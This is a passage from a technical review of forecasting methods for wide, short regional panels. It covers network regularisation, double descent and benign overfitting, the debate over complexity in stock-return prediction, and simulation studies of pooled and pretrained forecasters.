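Australian tourism data provide some evidence that group attention detects real structure. Ansari and colleagues forecast national totals and their regional components without giving the model information about which series add up to which, then measured the gap between each total's forecast and the sum of its components' forecasts. Grouping the series reduced the average gap from 3.8% to 2.0% in a panel with N = 89 and T = 36, and from 15.2% to 4.4% in one with N = 555 and T = 228. Forecasts that add up can still be wrong, but grouping also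 improved accuracy in benchmark tests, especially for short histories.

The choice of group matters because a series can affect every forecast in its group. The 2026 paper grouped 110 German consumer-price items by broader category, such as food. In the 2025 report's full cross-learning mode, each batch is one group, so the Leeds forecast can depend on which other regions happen to be in its batch.

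### Restricting a network's effective size

A network's effective size depends on how many parameters it has and how freely they can adjust. The usual methods for limiting effective size restrict different things, so forecasters often combine them.

A low-rank layer replaces a table of weights W with the product of two smaller tables, PQ. In the dense joint network, the table between the inputs and the hidden layer has 1,200 × 64 = 76,800 weights, while a rank-five version has (1,200 + 64) × 5 = 6,320. This limits the network to five combinations of the lagged values but, as in the VAR, does not prevent over-fitting on its own.

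*HADL FRAMEWORK FOR NOISE RESILIENT LONG-TERM TIME SERIES FORECASTING* (Dey, Kusch and Al Machot, 2025) instead uses low rank along the time axis. Its model averages adjacent dates to shorten a window of 512 values to 256, converts the result into cycles of different lengths, and forecasts up to 720 steps through one low-rank layer that all series share. For 720 steps, a full-rank layer would have 184,320 weights and a rank-ten layer would have 9,760. The model avoids mixing series because noise in one could spread to another. It was tested on panels with far more dates than series. The paper notes that researchers do not yet fully understand why low-rank networks sometimes outperform full-rank ones.

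Weight decay limits the size of the weights by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the loss, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. For a linear model with 20 uncorrelated predictors, each with a mean square of 1 over 56 rows, setting λ to 56 halves every coefficient. The model then adapts to the data about as much as one with ten free coefficients. An L1 penalty on the weights works like the lasso.

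Dropout limits how much the network relies on any one node. At each training step, it sets each node to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p. With p = 0.25, a node with a value of 0.6 becomes zero a quarter of the time and 0.8 otherwise, so its average stays at 0.6. Benidis and colleagues list dropout as the modern successor to L1 and L2 penalties in neural networks. Dropout can work badly on very short region vectors, where zeroing one or two entries removes much of the information.

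Early stopping limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. Training ends when the error on held-out dates has not improved for a set number of passes through the data, called the patience. Dey and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 100 passes with a patience of 20.

When training stops early, the forecast therefore depends on the starting point. Suppose a forecaster starts from the pooled carry-over of 50% and trains on Leeds alone, where least squares gives 90%. If each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, the estimate reaches 60% after about 29 steps. Stopping there gives the same result as partial pooling with a weight of a quarter on Leeds. Sen and colleagues choose initial weights that make their convolutional network forecast the average of recent values, so stopping training early leaves it close to a sensible forecast. Their proof that these weights produce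 the average requires non-negative data, so it suits price levels better than growth rates, which can be negative.

Networks trained from different random starting weights make different forecasts from the same data. Averaging their forecasts removes some of this noise without changing the networks themselves. If the noise adds 0.20 to the MSFE of a single network, averaging the forecasts of ten independently trained networks reduces that part to 0.02. Errors common to all ten remain, including those from a missed national shock. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the accuracy scores of ten runs, and Nguyen and Quanz averaged those of three. An average score describes the typical single network, and the squared error of the averaged forecast is at most the average squared error of the individual networks.

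### Tuning with only a few dates

If the forecaster reserves the last eight of the 60 quarters for the final test and the 12 before them for tuning, walk-forward evaluation covers quarters 41 to 52. Nguyen and Quanz also tuned on the windows just before their test period, but they had far more dates. Holding out regions instead of dates would save data but introduce the leakage described earlier.

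The 12 tuning quarters produce 3,600 errors, but comparisons between settings should treat these errors as 12 observations. For each quarter, the forecaster can average the squared errors over regions and take the difference between two settings. If that difference averages 0.02 and has a standard deviation of 0.07 across quarters, its standard error is 0.07/√12, or about 0.02. The difference could easily be due to chance, especially if the errors are correlated over time. A cautious rule is to choose the most restricted setting whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

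Chance differences matter more when a search compares many settings. If 20 settings are equally good and their tuning errors have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best one will appear about 0.037 better than average. Butera and colleagues could search over layer sizes and learning rates for every model because their panels were long. With only 12 quarters of data, it is safer to fix most settings in advance and try a few values for the settings that control sharing, such as the penalty on the region vectors or the number of factors.

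Early stopping uses held-out dates that the final model should train on. To include those dates, the forecaster can record the best number of training passes at each tuning date, then train the final network for the median number on all 52 quarters before the test. Each setting should use the same seeds, and the final forecast should average over seeds instead of using the one that did best in tuning.

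Chronos-2 needs less tuning because the forecaster can use it without changing its parameters. The main choice is how to group the regions, and there may be only three options: each region separately, regions grouped by state, or all regions together. Comparing these options over the 12 quarters requires 36 sets of forecasts and no training.

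## Whether more parameters than observations must harm forecasts

A model with more parameters than observations can still forecast well. The 1,200-coefficient VAR equation introduced earlier has infinitely many solutions that fit its 56 rows perfectly. How well it forecasts depends on which solution the software returns and on how the predictors move together. In regional panels the predictors share factors, which helps, but most panels are too small to benefit fully.

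### Error on both sides of the threshold

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model has just enough parameters to fit every observation exactly. A least-squares regression with n rows reaches it with n coefficients. With more coefficients, the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Suppose a single observation has an outcome of 2 and two predictors that both equal 1. The coefficients 2 and 0 fit it, as do 5 and −3, but the minimum-norm solution is 1 and 1. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that gradient descent reaches this solution in linear regression if every coefficient starts at zero. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, also approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero, so many papers call it the "ridgeless" solution.

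The earlier textbook case of over-fitting stopped at 50 predictors, short of the threshold at 56. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, give the terms needed to continue it. With K independent predictors, a noise variance of 1 and K above n + 1, the MSFE is

1 + s²(1 − n/K) + n/(K − n − 1)

Here s² is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome. Past the threshold, n rows give information about only n of the K directions in which the coefficients can vary, so the model loses a share 1 − n/K of the signal. The last term is the error from fitting the noise, and it shrinks as the model spreads that noise over more coefficients.

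The table sets s² to 1, so always forecasting the average gives an MSFE of 2. In the middle column, the outcome depends on four of the independent predictors. In the right-hand column, it depends on one latent factor, and each predictor is that factor plus its own noise of equal variance. The values past the threshold in that column are approximate.

| Predictors, with 56 rows | MSFE, independent predictors | MSFE, predictors sharing one factor |
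|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| 28 | 2.04 | 2.11 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 54 | 55 | 56 |
| 60 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 112 | 2.52 | 2.05 |
| 300 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| 1,200 | 2.00 | 1.07 |

The error spikes near the threshold and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. With independent predictors, the error falls only to that of a constant forecast, because the signal is spread too thinly across them to improve the forecast. When the predictors share a factor, the model comes close to the unavoidable error of 1. But a regression with a single coefficient, on the simple average of 300 such predictors, has an MSFE of 1.02.

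Near the threshold, extra data can make forecasts worse. With 50 independent predictors, the MSFE is about 4 with 36 rows and 11 with 56, and it is far higher in between. An expanding-window test of the 300-region panel covers that range, so an unpenalised model of this size could appear to fail halfway through the test. A well-chosen ridge penalty avoids this spike in error.

### When a perfect fit does little harm

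Benign overfitting means that a model fits noisy data perfectly and still forecasts almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution achieves this. Their answer depends on the variances of the predictors' principal components, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on. Two measures describe the components that remain after removing the k largest:

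r(k) = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

R(k) = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

Both equal the number of remaining components if these have equal variances, and both are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a constant multiple of n. Overfitting is benign if three ratios approach zero as n grows:

- **r(0)/n → 0.** The total variance is small relative to the largest component, so the rows are enough to recover the signal.
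- **k*/n → 0.** There are few strong components compared with the number of rows.
- **n/R(k*) → 0.** The weak components far outnumber the rows and have similar variances, so the noise is spread thinly across them.

Up to constants, the error from fitting noise is the noise variance times k*/n + n/R(k*). For the 300 predictors sharing a factor, k* is 1 and R(1) is 299, so the sum is 1/56 + 56/299, or about 0.21, compared with an excess error of 0.25 in the table. The 300 independent predictors also spread the noise well, but r(0)/n is 5.4, so the model loses most of the signal.

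### Why factors help and ordinary panels fall short

Carriero and colleagues show that a panel driven by a few factors meets the requirements on r(0) and k* as the number of series, N, grows. The variance of a factor that affects most series rises in proportion to N, so the total variance stays within a fixed multiple of the largest component's variance. The number of strong components equals the number of factors, which stays fixed.

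To meet the requirement on R, the idiosyncratic components need to have similar variances and little correlation with one another, and N must be much larger than T. If 30 of the 299 weak components in the example had ten times the variance of the rest, R would fall from 299 to 99, and n/R would rise from 0.19 to 0.57. Regional data could easily fail the requirement, because neighbouring regions share local shocks that no national factor captures.

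The theorem assumes independent rows, but consecutive quarters are dependent. Carriero and colleagues rely on an extension to dependent data, which requires the components to have broadly similar persistence. A very persistent national factor combined with short-lived local shocks would fit that assumption poorly.

They checked the requirement on a standard set of monthly US series with N = 122 and T = 798. The ratio T/R should be close to zero, but the lowest value they found was 44. Even equal variances could not have brought it below 6, because the panel has far more dates than series. Some of the values of R they report for a quarterly panel with N = 231 and T = 264 are below 1, which is impossible under the definition. The 300-region panel has more series than dates. With five factors and equal idiosyncratic variances, its ratio 56/R would be 0.19, which is still not negligible.

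### Synthetic copies and the kernel behind them

Carriero and colleagues generate more predictors than the data provide. They estimate the factors and loadings by principal components and keep each series' common component, the part the factors explain. They replace the idiosyncratic part with random draws of the same variance and add the resulting copy of the panel to the original. With B copies, a panel of N series has N(B + 1) predictors but no new information about the economy.

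They used the copies to trace double descent in forecasts of US inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment. They trained on 399 months and tested on the next 399. The 122 original series were too few to reach the threshold, and crossing it took three copies. For all four targets, the error rose sharply near the threshold, then fell and levelled off.

As B grows, this procedure approaches a method that needs no copies. A minimum-norm forecast uses the predictors only through the inner products between dates, which multiply matching values and add the results. Write c(i,t) for the common component of series i at date t. Averaged over many copies, the inner product between dates t and s approaches

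k(t,s) = Σ c(i,t) × c(i,s), summed over the series

because independent random draws cancel out. When t and s are the same date, the draws multiply themselves instead, which adds λ, the sum of the idiosyncratic variances. The forecast therefore approaches

k(now)′ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

where y lists the past outcomes, K is the table of k(t,s) for all pairs of past dates, I is the identity matrix, and k(now) lists the similarities between the present and each past date. This is kernel ridge regression. The kernel is the similarity measure k, and λ is the ridge penalty.

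The method's kernel is linear in the factors, so its forecast is the same as that of a ridge regression on the factors. Carriero and colleagues describe the method as pooling information from economically similar dates, however far apart they are. A least-squares regression on the factors also uses distant dates with similar conditions, and the kernel differs from it only by adding shrinkage.

The amount of shrinkage depends on the strength of the factor. If a factor explains a share a of the panel's total variance, the idiosyncratic components account for a share u, and the estimation window has W dates, the method keeps a fraction

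Wa / (Wa + u)

of that factor's least-squares coefficient, leaving aside the target's own lag. Suppose u is 0.4. With a 40-quarter window, the method keeps 95% of the coefficient on a factor that explains 20% of the variance, but only 67% on one that explains 2%. With a 120-month window, it keeps 98% and 86%. The number of series cancels out of the formula, so the benefit comes from restraining weak factors in short samples.

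### The forecasting test

Carriero and colleagues compared this factor kernel with the standard factor model. Both used the target's own lag and the same estimated factors, but the standard model fitted its coefficients by least squares. The forecasts ran from 1969 to 2025, and each used only a rolling window of past data.

| | Monthly panel | Quarterly panel |
|---|---|---|
| Series, before cleaning | 127 | 248 |
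| Estimation window | 120 months | 40 quarters |
| Series forecast better by the kernel, one period ahead | 92% | 96% |
| Series forecast better at longer horizons | 99% at 6 and 12 months | 96% to 99% |
| Average reduction in root mean squared error, one period ahead | 1% | 5% |
| Statistically significant share of the kernel's wins | 34% at one month, 50% at 12 | 9% at one quarter, 30% at eight |

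The quarterly panel is more relevant because its windows have about six times as many series as dates. A 5% reduction in root mean squared error corresponds to a reduction of about 10% in MSFE. At longer quarterly horizons, the reduction in root mean squared error falls to about 3%, although according to the abstract the gains increase with the horizon.

The win rates are limited evidence because the 248 series share many of the same shocks, so their results are far from 248 independent tests. The quarterly gain also varied over time. One quarter ahead, it averaged 0.7% in 1969–1989, 1.2% in 1989–2009 and 6.7% in 2009–2025, which includes the pandemic. Carriero and colleagues read this as the method becoming more valuable, but a few extreme quarters could also explain it.

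The benchmark may have been easy to beat in short windows. The selection rule could choose up to 20 factors, and fitting even ten coefficients to 40 rows by least squares adds about a third to the noise variance. The comparison did not include ridge regression with a tuned penalty or a model using only the target's own lags. The series were different economic variables for one country, not one variable for many regions.

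Carriero and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting works by building a suitable kernel, "not because overparameterization is intrinsically desirable". Their method supports this because it reproduces the effect of infinitely many synthetic predictors with a few factors and one penalty. It also doesn't fit the training data exactly, so its success is evidence for shrinkage along the factors rather than for exact fits.

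### The dispute over stock returns

Financial economists have argued about the same question with much larger models. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) claim that, compared with models that have more parameters than observations, simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. In their most striking example, they forecast a single series, the monthly return on the US stock market, training each model on only 12 months of data. They turn 15 predictors into 12,000 random features by taking sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums. A discussion-paper version attributes much of the resulting trading profit to the models' ability to predict recessions.

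Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the profit differently. With far more features than months, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. When the predictors are volatile, all past months are less similar to the current one and the weights shrink. The result is a strategy that follows recent returns and takes smaller positions in volatile times, whether or not the training data support it.

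Nagel tested this by comparing trading profits. The part of the large model's return not explained by market exposure had a t-statistic of 2.42. The t-statistic fell to −0.12 after he controlled for a kernel strategy built directly from the 15 predictors, and to 0.95 after he controlled for a simple strategy that weights recent returns and trades less when the predictors are volatile. He then altered the return data so that gains tended to reverse. The large model still traded in the direction of recent returns and lost money. In another test, he removed most of the predictors' information about returns but preserved their persistence and volatility, and the profits hardly changed.

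In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the method constrains those parameters. The distinction is sound, but it weakens the case for adding parameters for their own sake.

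Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, illustrate how far apart the two measures can be. They used monthly data for 1927–2020, again with 12,000 features and 12-month windows, and chose the ridge penalty using only past data. The typical fitted model adapted to the data about as much as one with 2.5 free coefficients. In 48% of months, the selected penalty was the largest available, which reduces the forecast to the average of the past 12 returns.

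Guo and colleagues also found clear double descent, but neither the ridgeless model nor the tuned one beat the historical average. Their theory accounts for both results. Even if the features have no predictive value, adding parameters reduces the damage from fitting noise, and the forecast approaches the historical average. A falling error curve is therefore not evidence that a larger model captures any predictive signal. Some points remain in dispute, but tests against simple benchmarks favour the critics in the 12-month case.

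Returns are an extreme case, since *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that models rarely explain more than 5% of their variance. House-price growth is much more persistent, so a forecast that extends recent growth might do well. A joint network trained on 56 quarters could score well by doing this, without learning anything from other regions, and only a comparison with a model that uses just each region's own lags would reveal it. Nagel adds that in a panel of many stocks, averaging also happens across stocks, so a shorter history may be enough to learn something real. The same argument favours global models, except for shocks that all regions share.

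### From linear regression to trained networks

The linear results show that a parameter count is not enough to predict a network's forecast error. A global network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 128 nodes has 17,281 parameters, close to the example's 16,800 training cases. An unpenalised linear regression with that ratio would produce very large forecast errors. For a network, the count only roughly indicates when an exact fit becomes possible, and early stopping or weight decay can prevent such a fit.

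How the method chooses among exact fits also matters for networks. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares two linear methods for building stock portfolios, one that chooses the minimum-norm solution and one that favours few non-zero coefficients. As the number of parameters grew, average returns levelled off for the minimum-norm method but kept improving for the sparse one. The sparse method did worse at lower complexity but eventually achieved a better balance of return and risk. A network's training procedure also favours some solutions over others, but it is usually not possible to specify which.

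The starting weights also matter in directions that the training data never cover. The minimum-norm solution sets the coefficients in those directions to zero, so an unprecedented kind of slump leaves the forecast unchanged. Gradient descent from random weights keeps the model's initial random response in those directions, and averaging over seeds adds no information about that kind of slump.

Bartlett and colleagues leave the extension of their theorem to deep networks as an open problem. The theorem requires the predictors to be linear combinations of independent variables. The features in very wide networks do not meet this condition, although such networks behave almost like linear models with a fixed kernel during training, and the variances of their components can fall slowly enough to resemble the benign case. The features of narrower networks also change during training, so no fixed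 kernel describes them.

Evidence from trained networks agrees with the linear theory on the need for shrinkage. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) used deep networks to forecast the distribution of one series, the unemployment rate, a month ahead from a large set of economic predictors. Shrinkage was essential, while nonlinearity improved accuracy only slightly. With shrinkage and model selection on held-out dates, the networks did not over-fit despite their size.

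## Simulations in which the true structure is known

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations that generate the data, and so knows how much of a forecast's error was avoidable and whether the regions had anything in common worth learning. Neither is known with real data. Researchers can therefore use simulations to test whether a method finds shared structure when it exists, and how much sharing information across regions reduces accuracy when it doesn't. Simulations can't show how closely real regions follow the chosen equations, and they favour methods from the same family as the process that generated the data.

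### Global networks on short series

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, generated series from five processes. The two linear ones are an autoregression with three lags and a seasonal process in which each value depends on the one 12 steps earlier. The first of the three nonlinear ones is the logistic map, an equation for population growth, with added noise. The second is a threshold autoregression, which switches between linear equations when a past value crosses a set level. The third is the Mackey–Glass equation, originally used to describe white blood cell counts, in which each change depends on a delayed value.

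For each process, they compared one long series, the same amount of data cut into 100 short series, 100 longer series with identical coefficients, and 100 longer series with different coefficients. Most results are averages over 1,000 simulated data sets, but those for the threshold and Mackey–Glass processes are over 100. The forecasts covered the next 3 or 12 steps.

The global models were a recurrent network, a feed-forward network, boosted decision trees and a pooled linear autoregression. Each network forecast was the median of ten runs with different starting weights. The local models were mostly linear autoregressions. The table gives the MASE, with N = 100 in every row.

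| Process | T | Recurrent network | Boosted trees | Pooled autoregression | Local autoregressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same coefficients** | | | | | |
| Three-lag | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Seasonal | 24 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| Logistic map | 60 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Threshold | 60 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Mackey–Glass | 60 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
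| **Different coefficients** | | | | | |
| Three-lag | 180 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Seasonal | 240 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Logistic map | 600 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Threshold | 240 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mackey–Glass | 240 | 1.11 | 1.59 | 1.97 | 1.82 |

On the short series with identical coefficients, the recurrent network beat the local autoregressions for all five processes. For the two linear processes, the pooled autoregression did about as well as the network, so the gain came from sharing data rather than from the network's flexibility. Flexibility helped with the nonlinear processes, most of all Mackey–Glass, where both linear methods failed.

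Choosing the right restriction for a local model could improve accuracy as much as adding data from 99 other series. The local score of 1.59 for the seasonal process comes from fitting 12 lags to 24 points. A local model with only the seasonal lag scored 1.04, the same as the recurrent network. For the three-lag process with 18 points, a two-lag local model scored 0.63, better than the correct three-lag model's 0.66, while a ten-lag model scored 1.03. The two-lag local model was the best of all when the panel contained only a few series, but the pooled autoregression overtook it as the number of series grew.

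Splitting the long series into short ones hardly affected the recurrent network. Its symmetric percentage error, which compares each error with the average size of the outcome and the forecast, was 18.0% on one series of 1,800 points and 18.1% on 100 series of 18 points each. The local three-lag model's error rose from 17.5% to 19.5%. A global model can use the short series almost as well as the long one because the simulated series share no shocks.

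When the coefficients differed between series, the local autoregressions were best for both linear processes. On the three-lag process, the recurrent network came closer to them when it was given ten lags (0.81) than when it was given three (0.86). Butera and colleagues' theory predicts this benefit from a longer window. The linear pooled autoregression's score stayed at 0.86 with ten lags.

Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that complex global models are competitive when series are short and differ from one another. Their evidence from the three-lag process is that the recurrent networks beat a ten-lag local model on short series, but this is a weak comparison because the local model fits 11 parameters to as few as 18 points. The threshold process offers better evidence. Even with 240 points per series, the local threshold model, which has the correct form, scored 0.51, worse than every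 global model.

They also tested whether giving the models a label for each series' group improves forecasts. They mixed four versions of the logistic map in panels of 100 series. The paper gives the series length as 600 points in one place and 240 in another. The label lowered the recurrent network's MASE from 0.87 to 0.84 and the feed-forward network's from 0.90 to 0.88. The pooled autoregression stayed at 0.87, as one would expect if the label only shifts the level of a linear forecast.

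The study dates from 2020, before pretrained forecasters were available, and its networks were slow to train. On one threshold panel with N = 100 and T = 240, the recurrent network took about three hours, the boosted trees ten seconds and the pooled autoregression half a second. Newer networks might do better on the nonlinear processes, but they can improve little on the pooled autoregression when the true process is linear and common to all series.

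### What pooling costs when regions differ

Pesaran and colleagues used only linear models, but varied the differences between series more systematically. Their simulated series follow

yᵢ(t) = αᵢ + βᵢyᵢ(t−1) + γᵢxᵢ(t) + eᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is a predictor whose value is known when the forecaster makes the forecast. The errors are skewed and have different variances across series, and the predictors differ in their persistence. The panels have N = 100 and T = 20, 50 or 100, and the results are averages over 10,000 simulations.

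The simulations use three levels of difference between series. In the low setting, only the constants αᵢ differ. In the medium setting, the lag coefficients βᵢ are also spread evenly over a range of 0.5, and in the high setting over a range of 1. The predictor coefficients γᵢ also vary more in the high setting than in the medium one. In a further version, γᵢ has a correlation of 0.5 with the predictor, so series with higher predictor values tend to respond more strongly to the predictor.

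The table gives each method's MSFE divided by the MSFE of separate estimation, for forecasts made when the predictors are one standard deviation from their means. Each cell lists the ratios for T = 20, 50 and 100.

| Differences between series | Pooled | Fixed effects | Empirical Bayes | Combination with individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.74, 1.00, 1.07 | 0.75, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.96, 0.99 |
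| Medium | 0.87, 1.16, 1.24 | 0.95, 1.12, 1.16 | 0.85, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.81, 0.97, 0.99 |
| High | 1.05, 1.46, 1.57 | 1.39, 1.54, 1.54 | 0.88, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.96, 0.99 |
| High and correlated | 1.07, 1.48, 1.60 | 1.40, 1.55, 1.55 | 0.88, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.79, 0.96, 0.99 |

With 20 dates, full pooling cut the MSFE by a quarter when only the constants differed. With 50 dates and medium differences, it was 16% worse than separate estimation. The lag coefficients in the second case have a standard deviation of 0.144, close to the crossover of about 0.14 that the one-coefficient formula gives for 50 rows when the noise and the predictor both have variance 1. The formula ignores the complications of lags, so the match is only a rough check.

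Partial pooling avoided the large losses. Empirical Bayes reduced the MSFE by 12% to 20% with 20 dates and by 2% to 6% with 50, and on average it was never worse than separate estimation. A panel of 60 quarters falls between the two longer lengths, so partial pooling could reduce the MSFE by a few percent for a model with only three coefficients per region. The reduction could be larger with more coefficients, since separate estimation would then add more error.

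The results depended much less on correlation between the coefficients and the predictor than on the size of the differences. Increasing N to 1,000 also had little effect, as the theory predicts.

Pooling looks much better when Pesaran and colleagues forecast with the predictors at their means, which the simulation does by setting each series' latest value to its true long-run mean. In the high setting with T = 20, the ratio was 0.82 for pooling and 1.17 for fixed effects. A pooled model can do well in this test by forecasting little change. It tends to forecast little change when the constants differ widely, because the common lag coefficient rises to account for persistent differences in level. The local model has to estimate the mean from 20 noisy values. A real forecaster would not know that a region was exactly at its mean, so the ratio of 0.82 is weak evidence about pooling in ordinary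 use.

They also tried a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the forecaster specifies prior beliefs about the spread of the coefficients instead of estimating the spread directly from the panel. Its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of prior. Empirical Bayes requires fewer such choices.

### Finding a factor that all series share

The series in both of those studies are independent apart from similarities in their coefficients, so another series' latest values contain no information about next period's outcome. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, simulated the opposite case, in which a joint model should do better. A latent factor z drives a target series Y and up to 16 other series:

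z(t) = ρz(t−1) + √(1 − ρ²) × u(t)

Y(t) = z(t) + ε(t)/√2

Xⱼ(t) = 0.75z(t) + √(1 − 0.75²) × ηⱼ(t)

The shocks u and ε are independent and standard normal. The factor explains two thirds of the target's variance and 56% of the variance of each of the other series. The noise ηⱼ in those series is as persistent as the factor, so separating the two cleanly requires several series, each with its own noise, rather than a long history of one.

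Choi and colleagues tested, without further training, five pretrained forecasters that can combine information across series: Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3, NX-AI's TiRex-2, The Forecasting Company's t₀ and Hitachi's CITRAS-FM. All five use attention to combine this information, but they differ in how they process each series over time. Each forecast covered eight steps and used 512 past dates, so T is at least 30 times N. The results are averages over five simulation runs with 256 forecasts each.

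They compared the forecasters with two references. The optimal forecast uses the true equations and coefficients but only the data available to the forecasters. The fitted state-space model, which treats the target's underlying signal as hidden, has the correct form, but its coefficients are estimated from the same 512 dates. The table gives the mean absolute error for ρ = 0.95.

| Forecaster | Target only | Target and true factor | Target and one noisy series | 16 different noisy series | 16 copies of one noisy series | One noisy and 15 irrelevant series |
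|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.7957 | 0.7600 | 0.7786 | 0.7725 | 0.7865 | 0.7896 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.7916 | 0.7534 | 0.7791 | 0.7587 | 0.7813 | 0.7792 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.7927 | 0.7825 | 0.7845 | 0.7819 | 0.7837 | 0.7923 |
| t₀ | 0.8022 | 0.7753 | 0.7859 | 0.7785 | 0.7860 | 0.7907 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.7898 | 0.7854 | 0.7871 | 0.7827 | 0.7830 | 0.7881 |
| Fitted state-space model | 0.7811 | 0.7358 | 0.7621 | 0.7404 | 0.7621 | 0.7642 |
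| Optimal forecast | 0.7752 | 0.7318 | 0.7599 | 0.7359 | 0.7599 | 0.7599 |

Knowing the factor's full history reduces the optimal forecast's error by only 5.6%, because the next shocks to the factor and the target's own noise are unpredictable. TimesFM-3 gained 4.8% from the factor's history and Chronos-2 gained 4.5%, so both used a clean signal well. TiRex-2 and CITRAS-FM gained about 1% or less. The factor's value also depends on its persistence. At ρ = 0.6, TimesFM-3 obtained part of the available gain and Chronos-2 almost none.

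A regional forecaster never observes the factor directly, so the test with noisy series is more realistic. An optimal estimate can explain 89% of the factor's current variance using one noisy series and 97% using 16, and the additional series lower the optimal forecast's error by 0.024. The state-space model achieved 90% of that reduction in error, TimesFM-3 85%, t₀ 31%, Chronos-2 25%, CITRAS-FM 18% and TiRex-2 11%.

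Chronos-2 improved more with four noisy series than with 16. Its error was 0.0072 higher with 16 series (standard error 0.0020), and it was higher in all five runs. Its improvement over a single series was therefore about 0.013 with four series and 0.006 with 16. TimesFM-3's error fell by 0.0094 between four series and 16. Adding regions to a Chronos-2 group can thus make forecasts worse even when every region carries new information about the factor.

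The optimal forecast ignores copies and irrelevant series. Chronos-2's error rose by 1.0% with 16 copies and by 1.4% with 15 irrelevant series. TiRex-2 was also sensitive to irrelevant series, but they barely affected TimesFM-3. The state-space model was unaffected by the copies only because Choi and colleagues removed exact duplicates before fitting it. Regional panels rarely contain exact copies but often contain near-copies, such as a city and the metropolitan area around it. The study did not test removing near-copies.

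For three of the forecasters, Choi and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicts the factor's current value from the numbers the network passes to its output layer. For Chronos-2, copies hardly changed how well this regression recovered the factor, but the forecasts became worse. The problem seems to lie in how the network turns the information into a forecast. Irrelevant series did make the factor harder to recover, reducing the share of variance explained from 79% to 77%.

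The state-space model had advantages that it would lose on a wide panel. It estimates the full covariance matrix of the shocks to all the series, which has 153 distinct entries for 17 series and 45,150 for 300. Estimating 153 entries is manageable with 512 dates, but with 60 dates a forecaster would need to restrict the matrix heavily, for example by assuming a few factors.

### Finding a link with a delay

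The ranking of the forecasters changed when Choi and colleagues replaced the common factor with a delayed link between two series, as when a boom in London reaches Reading later. The target equals 0.8 times the other series' value eight or 16 steps earlier, plus noise, so the 512-date history already contains every value needed to forecast the next eight steps.

In one set of simulations, adding the other series cut Chronos-2's mean absolute error from 0.795 to 0.524 with an eight-step delay, and from 0.811 to 0.602 with a 16-step delay. The lowest error attainable on average is 0.479. TimesFM-3 improved only from 0.795 to 0.791 with the shorter delay, and TiRex-2 from 0.796 to 0.794. In a comparable set, a sparse linear regression fitted to each history had an error of about 0.49, so each history contained enough data to find the link.

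Chronos-2 was therefore much better than TimesFM-3 at using a delayed link but much worse at combining many noisy measurements of a factor. A regional panel may contain both kinds of structure, and success with one kind is not evidence that a forecaster can use the other.

Further training improved Chronos-2's use of delays, but only within the range it trained on. In this experiment, a spike in one series produced a response in the other after a set delay, and each history of 768 dates contained nine earlier examples. Before this training, the forecast response averaged 0.21 times the size of the true one for delays of up to 48 steps. Training on such delays raised the ratio to 1.02, but it was only 0.10 for a delay of 64 steps and about zero for 80. The trained model also had 10.7% higher quantile loss, a measure of error across the whole predicted distribution, on 26 real forecasting tasks.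 Training on a simulated panel that resembles the regional one could carry the same risk if the simulated delays are wrong.

### Joint networks on wide, short panels

| Study | N | T | Shocks shared across series | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewamalage and colleagues | 1 to 100 | 18 to 6,000 | None | Global, trained on the simulated series |
| Pesaran and colleagues | 100 or 1,000 | 20 to 100 | None | None |
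| Choi and colleagues, factor test | 1 to 17 | 512 | One factor | Joint, pretrained |

None of these studies trains a joint network on a panel with far more series than dates. Hewamalage and colleagues include panels of that shape, with 100 series of 18 points, but their networks use only each series' own past. Pesaran and colleagues study the choice between common and separate coefficients, for which linear models are enough. Choi and colleagues test what existing pretrained networks do with related series, so they train none from scratch. Their histories are long enough that a lack of dates can't explain the failures; even the shortest would be 128 years of quarterly data. TimesFM-3 reads its input in blocks of 32 dates, so a 60-quarter history would fill fewer than two blocks.

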